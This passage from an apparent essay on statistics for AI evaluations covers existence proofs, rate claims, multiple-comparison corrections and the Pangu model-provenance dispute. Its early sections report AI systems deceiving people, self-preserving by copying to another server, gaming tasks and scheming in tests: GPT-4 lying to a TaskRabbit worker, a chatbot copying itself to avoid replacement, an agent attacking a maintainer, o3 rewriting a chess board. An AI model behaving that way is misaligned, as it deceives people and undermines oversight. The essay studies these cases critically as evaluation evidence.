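The transcript confirms both pieces of missing context and adds more. The instructions told the model to hire a human and supplied a TaskRabbit account and a false name. When the model got stuck at a CAPTCHA, the researcher replaced its next reasoning step with a hint that the worker could solve it. But the model wrote the lie itself, reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The CAPTCHA expired before the model could use the worker's answer, and the researcher ended the test there.

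The existence claim therefore still holds. An early version of GPT-4 told a person a lie that helped it with a task, and the published text contains no instruction to lie, although the set-up already included some pretence in the form of a false name. The model did not think of hiring someone, operate the website or get past the CAPTCHA. ARC Evals give no count of similar conversations, so the story can't be used to estimate how often such lies occur.

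People tend to leave out context when they retell such stories. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) recounts a July 2025 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher. Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after researchers said they would replace it, and concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". His conclusion about what the chatbot wanted needs different evidence from the claim that it copied itself.

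| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of a larger search |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | One authentic transcript | None, once someone has checked the transcript |
| The model does this in 2% of such cases | The number of samples, how they were chosen and what counted as a case | Inflates the rate if the evaluator picks the worst results |
| The model did this on purpose | A test against mundane explanations | Makes it more likely that one of them would produce such a transcript somewhere |

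### Existence proofs from ordinary use

*Lessons from a Chimp* also criticises researchers for writing elaborate fictional scenarios that encourage bad behaviour. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) respond to this kind of criticism by looking outside the laboratory. They collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X over five months, using search terms for AI misbehaviour and keeping only posts with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. One AI model cut these to 183,420, and a second scored those for evidence of scheming. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents, some of which they describe as "real-world proofs of existence".

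The highest-scoring incident involved an AI agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its system prompt, which didn't explicitly ask for an attack. This is good evidence that an agent can behave this way in ordinary use, and the 3.4 million posts don't weaken it.

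The total of 698 is less secure. It came from 895 posts, about one in 3,800 of those collected, so even a low rate of convincing fakes and misunderstandings could account for many of the incidents. About three-quarters of the incidents received the lowest score that counted. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the scoring model to assume a mundane error when in doubt. On a sample of 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

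The total also can't be turned into a useful rate, because nobody knows how many conversations the posters had with AI models. Incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that this could reflect heavier use of AI agents or better reporting, as well as a change in the models.

### What a rate claim needs

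A rate claim is about how often a model produces some behaviour under stated conditions. The definition of the behaviour can matter as much as the number of samples. In a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, models played chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and sometimes hacked the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept this finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8%. They object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that a model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Bad chess players often make unexpected moves too, and collecting more games would not show which moves were meant to confuse.

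A narrow definition can mislead too. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a test in which a detector for covert action registered a response from Claude Opus to a harmful plan only 12% of the time. The model had responded every time by openly flagging the plan in its report, which the detector didn't count.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) comes closer to supporting a claim about rates. It examines emails that 13 models wrote while doing business as agents. The main judge classed 12.58% of the emails as misaligned, with a 95% interval of 8.88% to 16.61%. Two judges from other model families gave 11.54% and 10.38%. However, most of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and agreement between judges that a claim is false doesn't show whether the model was lying or mistaken.

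Even a well-measured rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Anthropic (2026) tested frontier models from six developers and described the results as what researchers find when they "actively look for" serious misalignment. A high rate in such a test may reveal a weakness worth fixing, but it isn't an estimate of how often users will encounter that weakness.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst cases

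Evaluators can't test a model as many times as the public uses it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from smaller tests. The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it will show a given behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer once may still produce a harmful one in 1 of every 10,000 attempts.

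1. Take a sample of queries, such as 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. Researchers can do this by sampling many responses or, for a specific response, by calculating its probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity. The top score out of 1,000 is a 1-in-1,000 event, the second is a 2-in-1,000 event, and so on.
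4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, scores in the upper tail become rarer roughly exponentially. On such a line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability p of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or 0.75 times its earlier value, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

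| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 1 in 49 |

The method uses extreme results, which usually mislead people. The worst result from 1,000 queries gives a biased picture of a typical query, but an evaluator who knows how many queries were run can use it to help estimate the worst result from 100,000.

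Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the query counts they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

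A smaller experiment that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

All these tests drew the evaluation queries and the later ones from the same source, and none extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model. A forecast for billions of queries would also extend the line much further than anyone has checked. Such a forecast is still more informative than the 3/n rule, which treats a query that nearly caused a failure the same as one that never could have.

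### When a transcript looks deliberate

The size of the search matters again for claims about intent, which are the most alarming. Suppose ordinary mistakes produce a transcript that looks like deliberate sabotage once in 5,000 runs, while a model that is trying to sabotage its task produces such a transcript once in 100. If an evaluator looks at a single run and sees one, the Bayes factor in favour of sabotage is 0.01/0.0002, or 50.

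Suppose a red team searches 20,000 runs. Mistakes alone would produce about four such transcripts, and the chance of at least one is 98%. If the red team reports only that it found at least one, the Bayes factor is about 1/0.98, or 1.02, which is practically no evidence. The total count would be much more useful. A saboteur would have produced about 200 such transcripts, so finding only four would be strong evidence against sabotage.

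Nobody knows how often mistakes look like sabotage, so evaluators need control conditions that remove the supposed motive. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the models gave more wrong answers after researchers told them to. Ordinary instruction-following explains that result. Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies in effect treat perfect behaviour as the null hypothesis, although randomness alone would cause lapses. This is a fair criticism of claims about intent, but perfect behaviour is the right null hypothesis for a red team testing a promise that something never happens.

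Newer studies have more controls. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares scenarios that contain both a threat to the model and an opportunity to misbehave with versions that lack one or the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of cases on average when both were present, and substantially less often otherwise. But for GPT-5.4 mini and nano, the opportunity alone sometimes led to at least as much misbehaviour as the two together, so self-preservation would not explain their behaviour well.

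*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, is the most thorough response to the critique. It reports a preregistered study of 23 models in 11 scenarios, with 628,653 samples. The first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers adjusted them until some appeared. They consider this acceptable for showing that a safeguard can fail, but warn that it can spoil any later analysis of causes. Suppose an evaluator rewords a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The evaluator chose that wording because it produced a high rate of misbehaviour, so almost any change would probably lower the rate. A retest on fresh samples wouldn't reveal the problem if the chosen wording really does have a high rate.

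To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models. They then varied 12 features of the scenarios. Six should matter to a model that acts strategically, such as a conflict between its goals and those of the humans. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date or the instructions about how to reason. The two groups explained the misbehaviour about equally well. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time, so those effects are unlikely to be flukes of one scenario. Whether misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence against careful scheming, although the scenarios conveyed rather subtly whether it would.

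Even a large, controlled effect can have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, the Claude 4.5 models often failed to send an email that the user had requested, but they almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. The transcripts showed that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which is a reasonable response to a tense situation.

Reasoning traces can help distinguish a lie from an error, as in the TaskRabbit transcript, but they may not reflect what determined the model's output. An eye-catching line from a trace is also the result of a search. After an attack involving AI agents in July 2026, OpenAI published excerpts that included the phrase "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport disputes that the agents were plotting and mentions a suggestion that the model had been tuned to cooperate,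 which would make some of their communication less surprising.

Some people argue that the danger is great enough to justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes shouldn't affect how anyone assesses the evidence. They are right, but the stakes should affect how a developer responds to it. If an agent deletes a production database, its developer can restrict its permissions the same day, without establishing whether the deletion was deliberate.

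## Which comparisons belong in the count

How much to discount a striking result depends on how many other results someone could have reported instead, unless the claim is only that a model can do something. People who agree about the data can still disagree about this number, because it includes results that nobody reported and, on some views, analyses that nobody ran.

### From one scan to a whole laboratory

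When physicists find a peak at an unexpected mass, they have to decide where else a chance peak could have appeared. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, listed three possible answers: at any reasonable mass, anywhere in the same analysis, or anywhere in the whole collaboration's analyses. Grosso and colleagues, who include Lyons, use a similar series and match each level to a person's role. A graduate student may count only the masses in their own scan. The convener of a search programme may count every search in it, and the director-general of the laboratory could in principle count every analysis at every experiment.

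In an invented example, a researcher tests whether a model refuses more requests when users mention their profession. The researcher tries 40 professions, and the model refuses beekeepers unusually often, with a local p-value of 0.0001. The table treats all comparisons as independent.

| Scope | In physics | In the example | Comparisons | Global p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | One range of masses | 40 professions | 40 | 0.004 |
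| Several analyses | All searches in one programme | The team's 25 studies of user traits, with 40 options each | 1,000 | 0.095 |
| A whole laboratory | Every search at the laboratory | 50 projects of that size in a year | 50,000 | 0.99 |

The right row depends on how the result reached the person judging it. A manager who asked all 50 projects for their oddest finding and received this one should use the last row. A beekeepers' association that asked only about its own members could use the local p-value, because it would never have heard about a result for plumbers.

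Authors can also shrink the count without changing any data. If the team published its 25 studies as 25 papers, each paper would have a family of only 40 comparisons. Physicists still report the global p-value for the analyst's own search range, which is the narrowest scope and the easiest to reproduce. Grosso and colleagues accept this convention but consider a global p-value incomplete unless the analyst states its scope.

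Analysts can correct first for searching within each dataset and then for searching across datasets. The general search by the CMS experiment covers hundreds of combinations of particles. For each distribution, physicists first simulate about 100,000 null datasets to find how often chance produces a deviation as strong as the observed one anywhere within it. They then run a second round of simulations to measure how often at least one distribution gives a corrected p-value as small as the smallest one observed. An evaluator who tries many cut-offs on the scores of each of 30 benchmarks could likewise correct first for the choice of cut-off and then for the choice of benchmark.

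The second correction is unnecessary if a theory specifies how the results should relate to one another. When physicists know what proportion of a particle's decays go through each channel, they combine the channels into one test. Someone who can predict the size of a model's advantage on each of ten benchmarks can likewise combine the ten results into one test.

Comparisons are harder to count when a search looks for anything unusual. Grosso and colleagues warn that one machine-learning system looking for anomalies of every kind may check as many possibilities as a whole programme of targeted searches. The same applies to an auditing agent told to report anything odd in thousands of transcripts, even if its developers describe it as a single test.

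### Rosenfeld's estimate and the five-standard-deviation rule

Nobody formally corrects for everything a laboratory does. Physicists instead rely on the margin in their threshold of five standard deviations. The argument for that threshold came from Rosenfeld's estimate of 100,000 potential bumps a year. Each has a 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ probability of reaching five standard deviations by chance, so the field should see one such bump about every 35 years. Five standard deviations is also the Bonferroni threshold for about 174,000 comparisons at α = 0.05.

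The number of comparisons in a single AI evaluation dataset can exceed Rosenfeld's figure. *Rank Confidence Sequences* covers 395 models on six benchmarks, which gives about 467,000 pairwise comparisons. Even so, if all the models were equally good, the chance of finding at least one gap of five standard deviations would be at most 27%.

This margin is useful only if the p-values are accurate far into the tails, but Lyons notes that statisticians doubt they are. If most of a result's uncertainty comes from the apparatus and physicists have underestimated that uncertainty by a factor of two, five standard deviations become 2.5 and the p-value rises about 20,000-fold. An evaluator who treats a hundred samples from one prompt as a hundred independent observations can underestimate the uncertainty by at least as much.

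Lyons also objects to using one threshold for everything. Some experiments measure essentially a single quantity, such as the magnetism of the muon, and it is illogical to penalise them because other experiments search widely. He suggested a graded scale, to be used after trying to correct for the search: three standard deviations for a process that established theory predicts, five for the Higgs boson, seven for supersymmetry, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. The scale combines the breadth of the search with prior plausibility, the likely impact of the claim and the risk of unnoticed errors. It is therefore a sensible guide to caution but hard to use as a correction, since nobody can tell how much each factor contributes to a threshold such as the seven for supersymmetry.

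### Choices that depend on the data

Rosenfeld also worried about choices made after looking at a histogram. He wrote that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm" for a bump of two or three standard deviations to become one of four or five.

In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis and had the hypothesis in advance. They imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern healthcare or the military. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can find a reason for it, but could also have found a reason for an effect only among women. The researcher tests one difference and sincerely reports one p-value. But a p-value depends on what would happen with other data if the null hypothesis were true, and with other data the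 researcher would have tested something else. The family of comparisons therefore includes the tests the researcher would have run on other data.

Evaluating an AI agent involves many such choices. One is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its working memory. Epoch AI, a research group, found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, by up to 11% for one model and up to 15% for another. Those differences are as large as many of the gaps people use to rank models.

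Suppose two models solve the same share of tasks on average across scaffolds, about 70%, but the gap between them varies from scaffold to scaffold with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The usual standard error for the gap, which ignores this variation, is 2.9 points. The developer of one model compares the two on a single scaffold. If its own model doesn't win, someone reads the transcripts, finds that the model was struggling with the file editor, and reasonably switches to another scaffold.

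| Procedure | Chance that the developer's model wins "significantly" |
|---|---|
| What the usual formula implies | 2.5% |
| One scaffold, fixed in advance | 12.5% |
| A second scaffold if the first gives no significant win | 23% |

The 23% applies to the whole procedure, even when the first scaffold gives a win and the developer never tries the second. An outsider who sees only that run cannot tell the last two rows apart.

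It is often impossible to know what an evaluator would have done with other data, and critics can always imagine another choice the evaluator might have made. The evaluator can settle the matter by preregistering the scaffold, or by running every scaffold they would have considered acceptable and reporting the full range. Unlike preregistration alone, running them all also deals with the jump from 2.5% to 12.5%, which comes from treating one scaffold as representative of all of them.

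### Variants that never reached the leaderboard

Private testing, as with the 27 variants in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, creates a family that outsiders can't see. The inflation depends on the number of variants, K. If they are equally good and their measurement errors are independent and normal, the best score will on average exceed the true level by these amounts:

| Variants tested (K) | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
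|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The excess grows slowly, so most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. With 27 variants, the best score has about an even chance of being more than 1.96 standard errors too high, compared with a 2.5% chance for a single model.

Real variants differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score tends to find a better model but overstate how good it is. If the true differences between the variants are as large as the measurement errors, the winner of 27 will on average score 2.8 standard errors above the typical variant but be only 1.4 above it in true quality.

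The developer knows K but other people usually don't, so the leaderboard's operator has a strong reason to publish it. The operator could also remove the inflation by counting only votes cast after the developer has chosen which variant to release. This would not correct for the wider selection by readers, who notice whichever company happens to be on top.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE. Within days, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model. Its evidence was a similarity between the two models that seemed too great to be chance.

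The models are made of layers, and each layer contains four large grids of numbers, called attention matrices, that control how the model relates words to one another. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compared the models as follows:

1. For each of the four kinds of matrix, calculate the standard deviation of its numbers in every layer. This gives four sequences per model, with one value per layer.
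2. Rescale each sequence to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Calculate the correlation between each of Pangu's sequences and the matching one from Qwen.
4. Average the four correlations.

The results were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. The rescaling in step 2 makes the graphs easier to compare but doesn't affect a correlation. The procedure had therefore reduced models with billions of parameters to four short sequences of a few dozen numbers each.

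Yoon and colleagues calculated the same correlations for 12 models, which gave 264 correlations across 66 pairs. Most were between 0.3 and 0.7. They also checked several models with known origins, including one that Alibaba had made by "upcycling" (expanding an existing model into a larger one and training it further). These models' curves closely resembled those of their parents. This is evidence that the method can detect real descent, but it provides little information about how often unrelated models would look alike.

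The accusers then also compared three kinds of matrix in the feed-forward part of the network. After the first reactions, they added three sets of bias terms, the weights of a normalisation step and the size of the models' internal activations. Pangu resembled Qwen in all of these comparisons. According to sweetsky123's copy of the *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* project page, one or two kinds of overlap could be coincidences, but here there were "TOO MANY coincidences".

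This argument is strong only if the similarities are independent, and they may not be. They all come from the same two models, so anything that makes one statistic follow a similar course through the layers, such as a similar design or training recipe, could do the same to the others. Twelve matching statistics might therefore be much weaker evidence than twelve independent ones. The accusers also chose the later statistics when they already believed the claim, and nobody outside the group can tell whether they would have given a mismatch the same prominence.

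Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the company said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had not continued training another provider's model. Huawei acknowledged using parts of other open-source models' code, with the required copyright notices, according to *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang Yushuo, 2025). That largely explains another of the accusers' clues, a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, which zhangxinyue (2025) described for TMTPost, because the same notice would appear whether Huawei had borrowed only the code or the weights as well.

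### How alike are unrelated models?

Whether 0.927 is surprising depends on how similar two unrelated models usually are. The accusers used their 66 pairs as the reference class, and "most" of these had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The next table shows how much the answer depends on what share of the pairs "most" means. The calculations treat the pairs as independent and assume that correlations between unrelated models follow a bell curve after a standard transformation that spreads out values near 1.

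| Share of pairs between 0.3 and 0.7 | Chance that one pair reaches 0.927 | Any of the 11 pairs that include Pangu | Any of all 66 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80% | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

People who argued about the number of coincidences were mostly arguing about the less important question. Widening the family from 11 pairs to 66 raises the probability about sixfold at most, while changing the reference distribution raises it by a factor of more than ten billion.

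The 66 pairs were also a doubtful reference class. Most of the models Yoon and colleagues analysed came from Alibaba, so many of the pairs were related. Within Alibaba's Qwen family, the correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the top of that range is close to Pangu's score. A better class would contain independently trained models with the same number of layers, a similar design and similar training data, but few such models exist.

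Later work gives reason for caution about the method. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied it and several others to more than 110 pairs of models. Pairs that shared a base model scored close to 1, but the scores of independently trained pairs overlapped substantially with those of different-sized models from the same series, even around a cut-off of 0.92. (The paper rescales its scores to run from 0 to 1, so this may not correspond exactly to a raw correlation of 0.92.) Its examples of base models and their retrained versions scored at least 0.999. Pangu's 0.927 is lower, although training on the 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that Huawei reported could have weakened an inherited resemblance.

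Other measures have the same difficulty. Similar training data can make models' outputs misleadingly alike. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independently trained models sometimes behaved more alike than a parent model and its real derivative did.

Ruichong Zhang's *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (August 2025) used a different test, which did not need a reference class of other models. It compared how Pangu and Qwen represent the 101,486 tokens that both use. Each model represents a token as a list of 5,120 numbers. Zhang calculated the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. If the models began from independent random weights, this rotation should be random. If one model came from the other, the rotation should match the 5,120 positions in their lists one to one, possibly in a different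 order.

Zhang's score measures how close the rotation is to such a match, with a maximum of 5,120. Because the order was unknown, Zhang searched all possible orders for the best one and multiplied the p-value by the number of orders. That number is 5,120 × 5,119 × ... × 1, or about 10^16,770. After this correction, a score much above 280 would be extremely unlikely by chance. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, with a corrected p-value of 10^−3,222,373. Without the correction, it would have been about 10^−3,239,000.

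Zhang cautions that rounding errors make p-values this extreme unreliable and that the true value could be much larger. But even half the score would be far beyond what chance could produce. The test found no significant match between models known to be unrelated, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, or between two small models that Zhang had trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Two models with the same starting weights did match, so a shared starting point could in principle explain a match without copying. But it wouldn't explain why Pangu's positions were in a different order from Qwen's.

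The test is symmetric and can't show which model came first. Because Pangu was released about nine months after Qwen, Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights rather than the reverse. Zhang's test is much better evidence than the 0.927, which was a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for a public accusation. Huawei's denial came before Zhang's test.

### Hiding the real result among simulated ones

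Zhang could count the possible orders, but many searches have no list of possible results to count. For example, a reader of transcripts who notices that one model gives oddly evasive answers about money can't say how many other patterns would have seemed just as odd.

Gerald Lynch's program GAME, from Alvarez's Nobel lecture, suggests a way around this. Whoever looked at its mixture of real and simulated histograms searched all of them in the same way. In 2009 the statisticians Andreas Buja, Dianne Cook and colleagues developed the idea into a formal test, which they named the line-up after the police procedure. An evaluator comparing two models' transcripts could use it as follows:

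1. Make 19 decoy datasets by randomly swapping the two models' names on the transcripts, separately for each prompt.
2. Mix the real dataset in with the decoys and give all 20 to a reader who has not seen the real one.
3. Ask the reader to find the most striking difference between the models in each dataset.
4. Have a second reader, who doesn't know which dataset is real, rank the 20 findings.

If the names make no difference, the real dataset has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first, so a first place gives a global p-value of 0.05. Nobody has to list the patterns the reader might have noticed, because the reader had the same opportunity to notice them in every decoy.

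The smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of datasets, including the real one, so a p-value of 0.001 requires 999 decoys. AI judges can read that many, which no person would, and they can start each reading with no memory of the others.

The decoys must resemble the real data in every respect except the one in question. If the evaluator swapped names across prompts, for example, the real dataset might stand out only because it was the only one in which both models had answered the same questions. Realistic decoys are sometimes unaffordable. For the Pangu dispute, the obvious decoys would have been dozens of unrelated models of the same size and design, each of which would have cost a great deal to train.

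Researchers who study the origins of models have made comparisons easier to produce by using randomness already present in training. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models tend to memorize later examples better. Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a suspect model predicts the later examples in another model's training run better than the earlier ones. They compare the real order with random reshuffles. If the two models were independent, the real order would match the suspect model's predictions no better, on average, than the reshuffles. This holds whatever the training data contain, so the test doesn't require knowing how alike unrelated models usually are. It gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 known derivatives of open models. But it requires the original training order, so in the Pangu case Alibaba could have used it and the accusers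 could not.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses the models' weights instead. It simulates copies of each model that would have been equally likely if the two models had started from independent random weights, then checks whether the real pair is more similar than the copies are.

### Declaring the family or reporting several

Lyons recommended both deciding on the procedure before the analysis and defining the global p-value exactly in any publication. These protect against different things.

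An evaluator who declares the family in advance can't shrink it after seeing a promising result, and readers get one number with a clear meaning. But even in advance, an evaluator can easily declare a conveniently narrow family. The beekeeper researcher, for example, could have registered a study of 40 professions while planning 24 similar studies. Declaring a family also doesn't help with discoveries that nobody was looking for, which include many of the most interesting findings in red-teaming.

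Reporting the p-value at several scopes suits these unplanned findings better. The researcher could state that the local p-value is 0.0001, that it rises to 0.004 across the professions and to 0.095 across the team's studies, and that nobody has counted the rest of the company's work. A manager and a beekeepers' association can then each use the figure that matches how the result reached them. The risk is that the researcher gives the smallest figure too much prominence, for example by putting 0.0001 in the abstract and 0.095 in an appendix.

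For a planned claim, evaluators should base the headline figure on the declared family of comparisons and report figures for wider scopes beside it. For an unplanned claim, they should base it on at least the widest scope they can count. For either kind of claim, publishing the local p-value and the full list of comparisons, including private variants and abandoned scaffolds, lets readers who disagree about the scope calculate their own figure.

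When the scopes lead to different conclusions, as they do here with 0.004 and 0.095, asking the model a few hundred new questions as a beekeeper usually takes less work than arguing about whether the right count was 40 or 1,000.

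## Why the corrections fail when tests are correlated

Even if we agree that the beekeeper result came from 40 comparisons, that number alone doesn't determine the right correction, because 40 comparisons may not give 40 separate chances of a fluke. Suppose the researcher compared every profession with the same set of requests that mentioned no profession. If the model happened to refuse unusually few requests in that set, all 40 professions would look badly treated. Tests like these are positively correlated, meaning that a fluke in one tends to come with flukes in the same direction in the others.

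A second invented example makes the effect easier to calculate. A red team tests whether a new model is worse than the old one on 20 bad behaviours, and one judge scores all 20 from the same transcripts. The tests are one-sided, so a result can be significant only if the new model scores worse. The models are equally good. The test statistics follow normal distributions, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8.

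### Bonferroni and Šidák

The Bonferroni correction stays valid here, but it becomes stricter than necessary. With 20 independent tests, its threshold of 0.0025 gives about a 5% chance of at least one false positive. At a correlation of 0.8 the chance falls to 1.7%, so the red team could have used a threshold of 0.0092 and stayed within 5%. The stricter threshold requires about 30% more data to detect the same difference.

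This waste arises when the tests are positively correlated. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, notes that Bonferroni is close to the best possible method when nearly all the null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent or negatively correlated.

The Šidák correction assumes independent tests, and negative correlation can push the overall chance of a false positive above the intended 5%. Suppose an evaluator runs two one-sided tests of the same gap, one in each direction. They can't both give false positives at once, so their chances of a false positive add up. Šidák's threshold for two tests is 0.0253, which makes the total 5.06%. The total can't exceed 5.13% for any number of tests or any dependence between them, so the excess hardly matters. Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that the correction holds at any correlation for two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics, which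 covers most comparisons of average scores.

### Benjamini-Hochberg and positive dependence

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps its guarantee when tests are independent and also under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) explains this condition in plain terms. If the null hypothesis is true for one test, learning that its p-value is small must not make small p-values in the other tests less likely. The red team's 20 tests meet the condition, since a fluke on one behaviour makes flukes on the others more likely.

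Comparisons between pairs of models can violate this condition. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good, and an evaluator tests whether A beats B and whether B beats C. If B scores low by chance, the evidence that A beats B looks stronger and the evidence that B beats C looks weaker. If the three scores are independent and equally noisy, the correlation between the two tests is −0.5. *A more practical approach for the Benjamini-Hochberg FDR controlling procedure* (2015) says pairwise comparisons don't meet the condition and recommends the stricter procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published in 2001.

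The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence. It divides every Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. The reason for this odd-looking sum is that a false positive does more damage in a short list than in a long one:

1. Take a test whose null hypothesis is true. Its p-value falls between (k − 1)α/m and kα/m with probability α/m.
2. If Benjamini-Hochberg accepts a p-value in that band, it must have accepted at least k results in total. This false positive therefore makes up at most 1/k of the list.
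3. Adding up all the bands, the test contributes at most (α/m) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m) to the false discovery rate.
4. At most m null hypotheses are true, so the false discovery rate is at most α × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m). Dividing the thresholds by the sum brings the limit back to α.

Some kinds of dependence come close to this worst case, and *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) notes that the factor cannot be improved in general.

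For ten tests the sum is 2.93, so the thresholds begin at 0.0017, 0.0034 and 0.0051. Of the ten p-values used to compare the basic procedures, Benjamini-Hochberg kept six, but Benjamini-Yekutieli keeps only the smallest, 0.001. The next p-value, 0.004, is above its threshold of 0.0034, and the rest are also above theirs.

There would be no reason to use Benjamini-Yekutieli on this list, because Bonferroni kept two of the ten results, also works under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee. With ten tests, Benjamini-Yekutieli's thresholds are looser than Bonferroni's only from the third-smallest p-value onwards, and with 1,350 tests only from the eighth, so it's worth considering only when an evaluator expects a long list of real effects.

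It is less clear whether pairwise comparisons need this much protection. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) gives a guarantee for negatively dependent tests without the Benjamini-Yekutieli factor, and describes it as a first step towards tighter limits.

### False positives that arrive together

Suppose the red team makes no correction and counts every p-value below 0.05. The table shows how many false positives it can expect.

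| False positives among the 20 tests | If independent | At a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 64% | 19% |
| Chance of at least five | 0.26% | 7% |
| Chance of at least ten | about 1 in 90 million | 4% |

Correlation between tests doesn't change the average number of false positives. It makes an evaluation with none more likely, but it also makes one with many far more likely. At a correlation of 0.8, about one in 14 evaluations of equally good models would find at least five behaviours significantly worse by chance. A red team that found five could therefore reasonably rule out all five being flukes if the tests were independent, but not if they were this correlated.

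The false discovery rate is an average too, so a procedure can control it and still occasionally produce a long list of only false positives. Benjamini-Hochberg makes these lists longer, because every small p-value loosens the threshold for the others. If all 20 p-values were 0.04, it would count all 20 as significant, while Bonferroni would count none.

*Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues, 2025) reports such clumps in biological data. The study used simulated datasets and real ones with shuffled labels, so any feature flagged was a false positive. In data on DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, Benjamini-Hochberg correctly flagged nothing in over 95% of datasets, but in the rest it sometimes flagged as many as 20% of all features. In data on metabolites, which had only about 65 features,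 it sometimes flagged about 85% of them, or roughly 55 false positives in one dataset.

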